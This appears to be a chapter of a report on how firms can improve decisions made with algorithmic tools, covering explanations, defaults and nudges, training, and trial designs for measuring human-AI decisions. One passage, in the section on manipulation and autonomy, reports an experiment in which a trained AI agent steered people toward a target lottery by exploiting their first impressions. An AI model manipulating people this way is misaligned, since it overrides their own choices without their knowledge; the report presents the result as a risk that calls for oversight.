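A rough rule can capture much of the gain when the objective is fairly flat near its peak. In the newsvendor problem, the tip might be: "Order well above average demand if profit is more than half the price, and well below it if profit is less than half." Suppose this tip moved typical orders from 180 to 200 for the cheaper product and from 135 to 100 for the more expensive one. The combined loss would fall by 78%, from 112.5 francs to 25, although each order would still be 25 items from its optimum. But a fixed tip doesn't adapt to an unusual day, and it becomes harmful if conditions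 change and nobody updates it.

### Choosing a design for an observed failure

The table matches each failure that a firm might find in its decision log to the design with the best evidence.

| Observed failure | Design to try | Best evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept errors because checking takes too long | An explanation that makes errors quick to see | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Several experiments, but all with mazes |
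| People accept suspect advice without thinking | A brief warning when there is reason for doubt | *AI Watchdog* | Thin: 30 people in each group |
| People can't tell reliable recommendations from unreliable ones | Calibrated confidence | Agarwal and colleagues | Mixed: helped fact-checkers but not radiologists |
| People average their own forecast with the tool's in every case | A list of the tool's inputs | Balakrishnan and colleagues | One online experiment |
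| People ignore advice that appears constantly | Advice only when it is likely to help | Noti and Chen | One large experiment with a small gain |
| The tool's advice adds little to what people know | Recommendations designed for the cases where people are unsure | McLaughlin and Spiess | One large experiment with an artificial game |
| People follow a biased recommendation | Descriptive flags | *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* | One experiment, which included clinicians |
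| People have too much information to read | A few facts chosen for each case | Guo and Spiess | Thin: theory and simulation only |
| People start a complicated plan but don't finish it | A short tip about the step that fails | Bastani and colleagues | Thin: experiments with a virtual kitchen |

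## Defaults, reminders and incentives

A firm can also change how people respond to a tool without changing the tool's advice. It can make the recommendation the default, remind people to act, or pay them for results. Defaults and reminders are nudges, which alter behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or materially changing payoffs. Performance pay changes the payoffs, so it is an ordinary incentive. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea of nudges famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*.

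### A pension default

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 study of a large American company is the standard example of how defaults affect choices. At first, employees had to sign up for the company's pension plan. The company then began to enrol new staff automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. Among staff hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before.

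The default works mainly through inertia. An employee who means to join but keeps putting off the form is left out under the old rule but enrolled automatically under the new one. Some employees may also have taken the default as advice from the company.

The same inertia kept most participants at the default 3% contribution and in the default investment, a combination hardly anyone had chosen when they had to decide for themselves. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea add that their simulations suggest automatic enrolment might lower total savings after only a few years.

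Suppose that 49 of every 100 employees would join a savings plan on their own and save 7% of their pay. The average saving across all 100 is 3.4%. Automatic enrolment adds 37 people who save 3%, which raises the average to 4.5% if the original 49 still save 7%. But if 30 of those 49 accept the 3% default instead, the average falls to 3.3%, even though 86 people are saving instead of 49.

Other nudges compensate for limited attention or make use of loss aversion. A reminder brings a forgotten task to mind while the person can still act on it. Telling people how much money they will lose by doing nothing may have more effect than telling them they could gain the same amount by acting.

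### How large the effects are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of more than 200 studies, which had over two million participants in total. It measured effects by Cohen's $d$, the difference in average outcome between the nudged and un-nudged groups divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of 67% of the un-nudged group. Defaults had the largest average effect, at 0.62. Effects varied so much that Mertens and colleagues expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

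They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are more likely to be published. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 and researchers test it with 50 people in each group. Chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.2 either way, so the result is statistically significant only if the estimate exceeds roughly 0.39. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be at least roughly four times the true effect.

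Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The evidence favoured an average effect of zero for nudges that provide information and for those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders. It was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Using only the most precise estimate from each study, Maier and colleagues found weak evidence for a small overall effect of 0.11.

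Some nudges can have sizeable effects even when the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) calculates that, under Maier and colleagues' model, true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve around 0.04, about one nudge in five has an effect above 0.3, and nearly half backfire. Yet 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, so the model has to assume that a great many negative results went unpublished. Replication Index says the data fit another explanation equally well, in which most nudges have very small effects, a few have large ones, and few backfire. Its own analysis, which used only the positive results, predicts that about 72% of the significant ones would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

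Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure outcomes. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, was from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who cleared their plates all had the same recorded consumption, which made the standard deviation very small and the standardised effect very large. Measuring calories in the whole meal gave an effect of about 0.8.

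### Trials run by governments

A better way round publication bias is to find a set of trials in which nobody could hide the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. They compared 126 of these trials with 26 from academic journals:

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
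|---|---|---|
| People in the trials | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of publication. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error. Academics also more often met people in person or redesigned the choice, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. These differences in the nudges and trials could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, but they overlap with differences in sample size, so the causes are hard to separate. One doubtful paper also widened the gap. The statistics blog Data Colada notes that it reported a tripling in the share of shoppers choosing organic bananas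 after a sign showed that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same. Dropping that paper cuts the academic average from 8.7 points to 6.4.

The comparison leaves out changes to defaults, which the government units could rarely make. So 1.4 points is a reasonable guess for the effect of a reworded email from a tool, but probably too low for that of a preselected recommendation. A reworded email costs almost nothing, so a 1.4-point effect can still be worthwhile.

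Newer syntheses also find small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication bias. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, in which the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero. That synthesis found no reliable way to tell which kinds of nudge work, and rated most of the 14 meta-analyses low in quality.

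Most of this research concerns consumers and citizens, but the users of optimisation tools are often professionals. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* combined studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk to patients about the aims of their treatment. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. However, the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by 47, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, an earlier review, found that defaults seemed most effective for decisions made inside an electronic system, such as prescriptions and test orders, which is also where people use most optimisation tools.

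### Warnings, pay and feedback

The most detailed test with an algorithmic tool involved the finance app Mint, which used machine learning to predict which customers would overdraw their bank accounts in the coming week. Ben-David, Mintz and Sade (2020), in *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention*, randomly assigned 39,607 of the customers it flagged to get no warning, Mint's existing email, or one of two simpler emails, one about avoiding fees and the other about saving money.

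| Warning | Opened at least one email | Followed a link | Fall in fees after one week | Fall in fees after four months | Average saving over four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing email | 27.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 3.3% | $9.33 |
| Simpler, "avoid" | 30.9% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | $25.16 |
| Simpler, "save" | 30.5% | 1.5% | 9.4% | 4.9% | $13.85 |

Simplifying the email made the first-week fall in fees about three-quarters larger. The "avoid" and "save" versions did equally well in the first week, but the effect of "save" then faded. This fits loss aversion, though we can't tell from the experiment whether loss aversion was the cause.

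Customers had little reason to distrust these warnings, yet more than two-thirds never opened one. The warnings were also less effective for people in the lowest quarter of incomes. These people may have been avoiding bad news or have had too much else to deal with. Or they may have had no other money to move into the account, in which case rewording the warnings would not have helped.

The portfolio alerts that Bianchi and Brière studied also work through attention. Investors who used them became more attentive to drift from their targets and rebalanced more often. This evidence is observational, so it is weaker than the evidence from the overdraft experiment. Such alerts have the advantage of arriving only when the investor has something to do.

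Loss framing can change whether people want a tool's help. Suppose one contract pays a worker 50 cents for each right answer to 20 questions, and another starts with $10 and deducts 50 cents for each wrong one. Sixteen right answers earn $8 under either. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that in experiments by Bockstedt and Buckman, participants preferred human help when the task offered gains but became more open to AI help when poor performance meant a loss. In one of these experiments, described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), participants strongly preferred a human when they were earning rewards, but that preference disappeared when they faced losses. The consultancy recommends presenting AI to staff as a safeguard against errors. That could suit a tool that does prevent errors, but the wording would attract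 people to a poor tool just as well.

In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, people estimating Airbnb prices also relied more on an algorithm's advice, and tried harder, when their pay depended on accuracy or on beating others. Telling them that the algorithm incorporated human expertise increased reliance as well, especially among those on fixed pay. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises the experiment and reports that incentives didn't reduce performance, but not that they improved it.

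Paying people for accuracy doesn't always make them use the tool more. In the experiments where AI advice was usually wrong, participants who were paid for accuracy asked for it less often. Firms should want this response, but it depends on people having some idea of how good the advice is. An accuracy bonus had no consistent effect on the people checking greenhouse gas figures.

Feedback supplies some of that knowledge. In the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, feedback raised managers' delegation to the algorithm from 34% to 50%, while explaining the algorithm had little effect. Unlike a default, feedback can also show managers who choose well that they should keep making the decisions themselves.

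### When the default is wrong

Preselecting a tool's recommendation makes people more likely to accept it whether it is good or bad. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are bad. Accepting a good one gains $G$ compared with what the person would otherwise have done, and accepting a bad one loses $L$. If the default raises acceptance of both by $\Delta$, the average gain per recommendation is

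$$\Delta\,[(1-e)\,G - e\,L],$$

which is positive only when

$$e < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a good recommendation gains €10, a bad one loses €90, and the default raises acceptance from 60% to 85%. The limit is then an error rate of 10%. For every 1,000 recommendations:

| Tool's error rate | Extra good recommendations accepted | Extra bad recommendations accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
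| 2% | 245 | 5 | +€2,000 |
| 10% | 225 | 25 | €0 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | −€2,500 |

In all three rows adherence rises by 25 percentage points, so a firm that measured only adherence would count each as the same success.

The table is based on the assumption that people can't tell good recommendations from bad. If they can, a default may do more damage, because it also discourages their useful overrides. This is a form of automation bias caused by the firm's own screen design. Suppose people would have accepted only 30% of the bad recommendations, and the default raises that to 75%. The default is then worthwhile only if the tool's error rate is below about 6%.

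A firm can limit the damage by preselecting only some recommendations. Suppose the tool is wrong in 2% of cases in one half of its workload and 18% in the other, or 10% overall. Under the table's assumptions, preselecting every recommendation gains nothing, but preselecting only those in the reliable half gains €1,000 per 1,000 cases. The car-parts chain could preselect the removal of mature products, where its buyers' overrides lost money, and leave the box blank for new products, where their overrides made money.

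The layout of a screen can also create a default. The hotels' pricing software made accepting a recommendation much easier than setting a different price, so the recommendation was in effect the default for any price change.

### Manipulation and autonomy

Critics object that nudges work by using people's biases instead of giving them reasons. Defenders usually reply that some default is unavoidable. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, the default before the rule change was not to save. An ordering screen has to show the tool's figure, last week's order or an empty box, and each affects what people order. A firm therefore can't avoid influencing the choice, but that doesn't justify any particular influence, though an empty box at least makes people choose an amount themselves.

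Another reply is to tell people about the nudge, for example by printing "we have filled in the tool's recommendation" beside the box. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* cites research suggesting that this openness builds trust. Disclosure addresses the objection that the nudge is hidden, but a buyer too busy to check the figure is probably also too busy to think about the notice.

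*Algorithmic Nudging* (Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes nudges by whether they help the person nudged, society or the designer. A single nudge can combine these aims, and it can burden some people more than others. When households get a green energy supplier by default, those who stay with it tend to be poorer than those who switch to a cheaper one, so poorer households may pay more towards tackling climate change. Similarly, a ride-hailing platform that preselected its recommended waiting spots for drivers could shorten passengers' waits while disadvantaging the drivers with the least time to look for better ones.

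An AI system may influence people through a method that nobody chose. Schmauder and colleagues describe an experiment by Amir Dezfouli and colleagues in which people chose between two lotteries 100 times. Each lottery had to pay out exactly 25 times, but an AI agent decided when. If the payouts were random, people should choose each lottery about half the time. The trained agent got them to choose its target lottery 70% of the time. It adapted to how each person played, and with some players it exploited the lasting effect of first impressions.

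Participants had no reason to prefer either lottery at the start, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI system could overturn a settled preference as easily. But the agent needed only a target and feedback, not a theory of human bias, and a firm that trained its tool to maximise adherence would give it both. Schmauder and colleagues call for experts from several disciplines to oversee such systems, because their designers may not know which weakness a successful nudge exploits. A simpler precaution is to score the tool on the results of decisions and let it choose only among displays that people have approved. Someone would still have to decide whose results count, and the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises organisations on influencing behaviour, lists who sets the goals as a major risk.

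### Training people instead

A boost aims to improve people's abilities, for example by teaching them to read probabilities better or combine two forecasts, whereas a nudge leaves those abilities as they are. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) trace the two approaches to the dispute between Kahneman and Tversky's programme and Gigerenzer's. Designers of nudges take people's biases as given and work around them, while designers of boosts assume that people can learn rules that suit their environment. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig argue that both policies rest on assumptions that go beyond what their underlying theories support, and that this is truer of nudging.

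In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig present boosts as an answer to the objections about autonomy, since a boost doesn't rely on a benevolent designer. People who have learned a skill can also decide not to use it. In practice boosts and nudges can look alike, as Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit* points out. A note on an ordering screen that says "this forecast already includes cancellations" changes the display, but it may also teach buyers to ask what a forecast includes.

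For a tool's users, the important difference is that training can change acceptance of good and bad recommendations in opposite directions. Suppose a course raises acceptance of good recommendations from 60% to 65% and lowers acceptance of bad ones from 60% to 40%. With the gains and losses used above, the course and the default compare as follows for every 1,000 recommendations:

| Tool's error rate | Gain from the default | Gain from the course |
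|---|---|---|
| 2% | €2,000 | €850 |
| 10% | €0 | €2,250 |
| 20% | −€2,500 | €4,000 |

The default is better when the tool is very accurate, and the course is better when it is less accurate. However, the course's effects are invented, and real courses may achieve much less. Schweitzer and Cachon's students had studied the newsvendor problem but still ordered too close to average demand. Hundreds of rapid results in a simulator, by contrast, improved people's orders. A firm choosing a boost should therefore favour practice with quick feedback over a lecture.

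There is little direct evidence on which approach lasts longer. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, argue for relying more on boosts. A skill can in principle outlast the course that taught it. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, note that when a behaviour takes continued self-control, changes to people's surroundings or information tend to lose their effect once they end. But a default on an ordering screen can stay in place and apply to every new employee from the first day, while a course takes staff time and the firm has to repeat it as people leave.

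## Testing whether decisions have improved

A default, a training course and a redesigned screen can all change how often people follow a tool's recommendations, but a firm can tell whether they improve decisions only by comparing results.

### Setting up the test

The firm should first choose an outcome it cares about, such as profit per product or late deliveries per thousand, and decide how long after the decision to measure it. Few researchers measure such outcomes. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of decision support systems in hospitals in which only 29 of 3,113 potentially relevant articles dealt with economic consequences.

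In a random sample of cases, staff should record their own decision before they see the tool's, as with the override log. The firm should analyse this sample separately, because committing to an answer first can change how people use advice.

The firm should randomly assign each case to a person alone, the tool alone, or a person who sees the tool's recommendation. If staff choose when to consult the tool, they may do so mostly in hard cases, which would make the tool look worse than it is. Comparing people with and without the tool shows whether it helps them, and comparing people who use the tool with the tool alone shows whether they add anything. People who learn from the tool may apply the lesson to cases they decide alone, which hides part of the tool's benefit. Randomising whole shops instead of single cases reduces this problem but takes more data.

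Decisions are harder to test when the law requires a person to make them, or when some outcomes remain unknown. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that had both difficulties. Judges chose between imposing cash bail and releasing people without payment, and whether they saw an algorithm's recommendation was decided at random. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

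Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in judges' errors without knowing how many errors they made in either group. Suppose judges decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases with the tool's recommendation and another 1,000 without it. With it, they impose bail on 40 more people, and 15 fewer of the people they release commit a new offence. The cases in the two groups differ only by chance, so judges must have imposed bail on 15 more people who would have offended and 25 more who would not. They made 15 fewer errors by releasing people who offended and 25 more by imposing bail on people who would not have, a net increase of 10 errors. The tool alone decided no cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on how much better or worse it would have done.

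### Why adherence and forecast accuracy can mislead

In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, partly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. A court aiming to raise adherence would still have judged the tool a success. More adherence might have helped elsewhere. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites a study in which following the algorithm would have put considerably fewer people in jail without reducing public safety.

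Forecast accuracy can be a misleading measure when some errors cost more than others. Suppose a shop sells nine low-margin products, where each unit of forecast error costs €1, and one high-margin product, where it costs €20. Forecast A misses by 10 units on each low-margin product and by 30 on the high-margin one, while forecast B misses by 15 and 5. A is more accurate, with an average miss of 12 units against 14, but its errors cost €690, compared with €235 for B. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reaches the same conclusion from the car-parts experiment on forecast adjustments.

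### Counting overrides and acceptances in 100 cases

Suppose staff make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a tool that is right in 80 of them:

| | Tool right (80 cases) | Tool wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 70 right acceptances | 12 wrong acceptances |
| Person overrides | 10 harmful overrides | 8 helpful overrides |

Together, staff and tool get 70 + 8 = 78 decisions right. If staff alone would have got 70 right, the tool has helped them. But the tool alone would have got 80 right, so the staff's overrides reduce the number of correct decisions by two.

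The value of keeping a person in the decision also depends on what the errors cost:

$$\text{net value} = (\text{helpful overrides} \times \text{saving}) - (\text{harmful overrides} \times \text{loss}) - \text{cost of staff time}.$$

If every error costs €50 and each review takes €2 of staff time, the net value is 400 − 500 − 200 = −€300. If the errors that staff catch would instead have cost €200 each and the other amounts stay the same, the net value is 1,600 − 500 − 200 = €900. Whether the same overrides are worth keeping therefore depends on how much the errors they prevent would have cost the business.

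With only a hundred cases, the gap between 8 helpful and 10 harmful overrides could easily be chance. A firm with these rates would need about 1,800 cases to detect the gap at two standard errors. The firm may also have to carry out some of the rejected recommendations to fill in the table, as the car-parts chain did. Where there are more than two options, a person can override a wrong recommendation and still choose badly.

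### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis of such comparisons. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measures effect sizes with Hedges' $g$, which is Cohen's $d$ corrected for small samples.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The loss was concentrated in decisions between fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimated gain was 0.19, although that could be due to chance.

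When people working alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

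Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI only and shares almost no studies with the earlier synthesis. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers:

| Comparison | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
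| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second figure for 2026 is much less certain than the first, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, but remains statistically significant. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, so publication bias may have inflated the +0.53.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, which supports dividing the decision instead of having a person review every answer. However, the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the synthesis. A second agent, from another company's model family, found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers, but the human checks were small.

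The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are older than those a firm would buy today. A stronger model makes it harder for a person to add anything on tasks the model already does well. But a firm can't learn from an average across experiments which of its staff would add something, or on which tasks. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) makes the related point that comparing average performance with and without AI can't explain why a human-AI combination succeeds.

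### When a combination can't beat its better member

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when a person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone. They divide cases into types. For type $i$, let $h_i$ be the person's average error, $a_i$ the algorithm's, and $w_i$ the weight on the person, between 0 and 1. They assume that the error of the combination is

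$$c_i = (1-w_i)\,a_i + w_i\,h_i,$$

so for each type it lies somewhere between the two. If $H$, $A$ and $\bar w$ are the averages of $h_i$, $a_i$ and $w_i$ over all cases, the average error of the combination is

$$A + \bar w\,(H - A) - \operatorname{cov}(w, a-h).$$

Suppose the algorithm is better on average, so $A$ is smaller than $H$. The middle term is the harm from relying on a less accurate person, and the last term is the benefit of relying on that person mainly where the algorithm does relatively badly. The combination beats the algorithm only if the benefit exceeds the harm.

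It follows that the combination can't beat its better member in any of these situations:

- The person and the algorithm each have the same error on every type of case.
- One of them is at least as good as the other on every type.
- The person has the same weight on every type.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with doctors who grade the severity of a disease. Each type makes up half of the patients:

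| Patients | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Error together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Here the weighting adds 0.125 to the error and removes 0.175, so the error falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the doctor's errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's were 0.35 and 0.65, each one's average would be unchanged, but the same weights would give an error of about 0.53, worse than the 0.50 from the algorithm alone.

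In the table, type 2 patients do worse with the combination than with the doctor alone (0.46 against 0.35). Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever a combination beats both of its members on average, it can't have improved on the person for every type of case. A firm should therefore look at results for different groups of customers or patients as well as the average.

The assumption about $c_i$ suits decisions in which a person picks either their own answer or the tool's. It fails when averaging the two answers cancels out their errors. In the earlier example of unbiased forecasts with independent errors, a fixed advice weight of 0.8 gave a more accurate result than either forecast. The assumption also fails when a manager corrects the tool's forecast for a cancelled order, because the corrected figure can be better than both the tool's forecast and the manager's own.

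### Learning from cases that nobody checks

Experience can mislead staff about whether to trust a tool. In the biopsy model of de Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, for example, the doctor finds out whether a patient has a disease only by doing a biopsy, and so gets no feedback on patients who don't have one.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The doctor knows the machine is either good, flagging 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, or poor, flagging 60% and 20%. The doctor's own accuracy is in between. The machine is in fact good, and the doctor starts by following it. It flags 180 patients, and biopsies find disease in 90 of them. The other 820 go home without a biopsy, so nobody learns that the machine was right about 810 of them.

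Each confirmed case is 1.5 times as likely with a good machine as with a poor one (0.9/0.6), and each false alarm is half as likely (0.1/0.2). Together, one confirmed case and one false alarm multiply the odds that the machine is good by 0.75, so the doctor's confidence falls. Eventually the doctor overrules the machine and chooses patients for biopsy by personal judgement. Those biopsies also test the machine's all-clears, most of which are right, so the doctor's confidence recovers and the cycle starts again.

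De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough (in this example, below about 16% of patients). If the machine is poor and the disease is common (above about 36%), the doctor may instead become permanently convinced that the machine is good. So frequent overriding isn't always a sign of algorithm aversion, as the researchers' own institution notes (ESMT Berlin, 2023).

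The doctor in this model is rational except in ignoring the cases that nobody checks. De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a doctor who applied Bayes' rule to those cases would learn whether the machine is good or poor. A poor machine would have flagged 240 patients instead of 180, so the number of all-clears is evidence of the machine's quality. But few doctors would make that calculation, and it requires knowing the error rates of good and poor machines in advance.

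Seeing every outcome would also show the doctor the truth, but random checks give similar information with less work. The hospital could follow up a random one in ten of the patients who went home, and count each result ten times when estimating the machine's accuracy. It could use later medical records or a second scan, since a biopsy would be hard to justify. In the example, 82 follow-ups would find only one missed case on average, so the hospital would have to pool many months of results. A retailer can check more easily by keeping a few randomly chosen products that both the tool and the buyer wanted to drop.

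### What laboratory studies leave out

Most experiments in this field use paid participants with little at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount.

A study participant paid a flat $2.50 loses nothing by accepting a wrong recommendation, and earns more per hour by accepting it quickly. A loan officer may have to explain a bad loan to a manager, but may also be busier than the participant and more worried about being blamed for an override. Low-stakes experiments could therefore overstate or understate automation bias. Adding a bonus doesn't reproduce the officer's pressures, because it motivates participants with money rather than with the consequences of the decision.

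Laboratory tools also tend to be wrong more often than tools a firm would buy, because researchers need enough errors to study. In the pathology experiment, the AI was often wrong on about half of the images. Results from such a test may not carry over to a more accurate tool. In the table of 100 cases, staff caught 40% of the tool's errors and overrode 12.5% of its right answers. If they did the same with a tool that was right 98% of the time, then in 1,000 cases they would correct 8 errors and introduce about 120. They would probably override a more accurate tool less often, but the original experiment can't show how much less.

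Field experiments such as those at the car-parts chains and Zalando avoid many of these problems, but each covers one company and one tool. A firm that can't run its own trial should give most weight to studies with similar staff, stakes and error rates. Firms that run their own trials should repeat them after a major update to the tool, because the share of overrides that help may have changed.

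### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

European law relies partly on human oversight to catch AI errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, but normally not a tool for ordering pastries. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that this awareness improves decisions.

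Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU revised the timetable in 2026, so a provider should take its date from the amended Act rather than older guidance.

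*Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection regulator's research laboratory (LINC), identifies users' misplaced trust and the opacity of the systems as the two main obstacles to effective oversight. The evidence suggests that awareness alone won't correct misplaced trust, though few experiments have tested this directly. Warnings didn't protect writers from biased autocomplete suggestions, and the *AI Watchdog* warnings worked without raising people's reported awareness of manipulation. In an experiment that Walter describes, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias, but people who know that a tool is biased may still not know which of its recommendations to reject.

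A provider or employer can test oversight directly by planting known errors among real recommendations and counting how many of the errors staff catch, with a safeguard that stops the planted errors from taking effect. If staff catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. The tester should also count how many correct recommendations staff reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.
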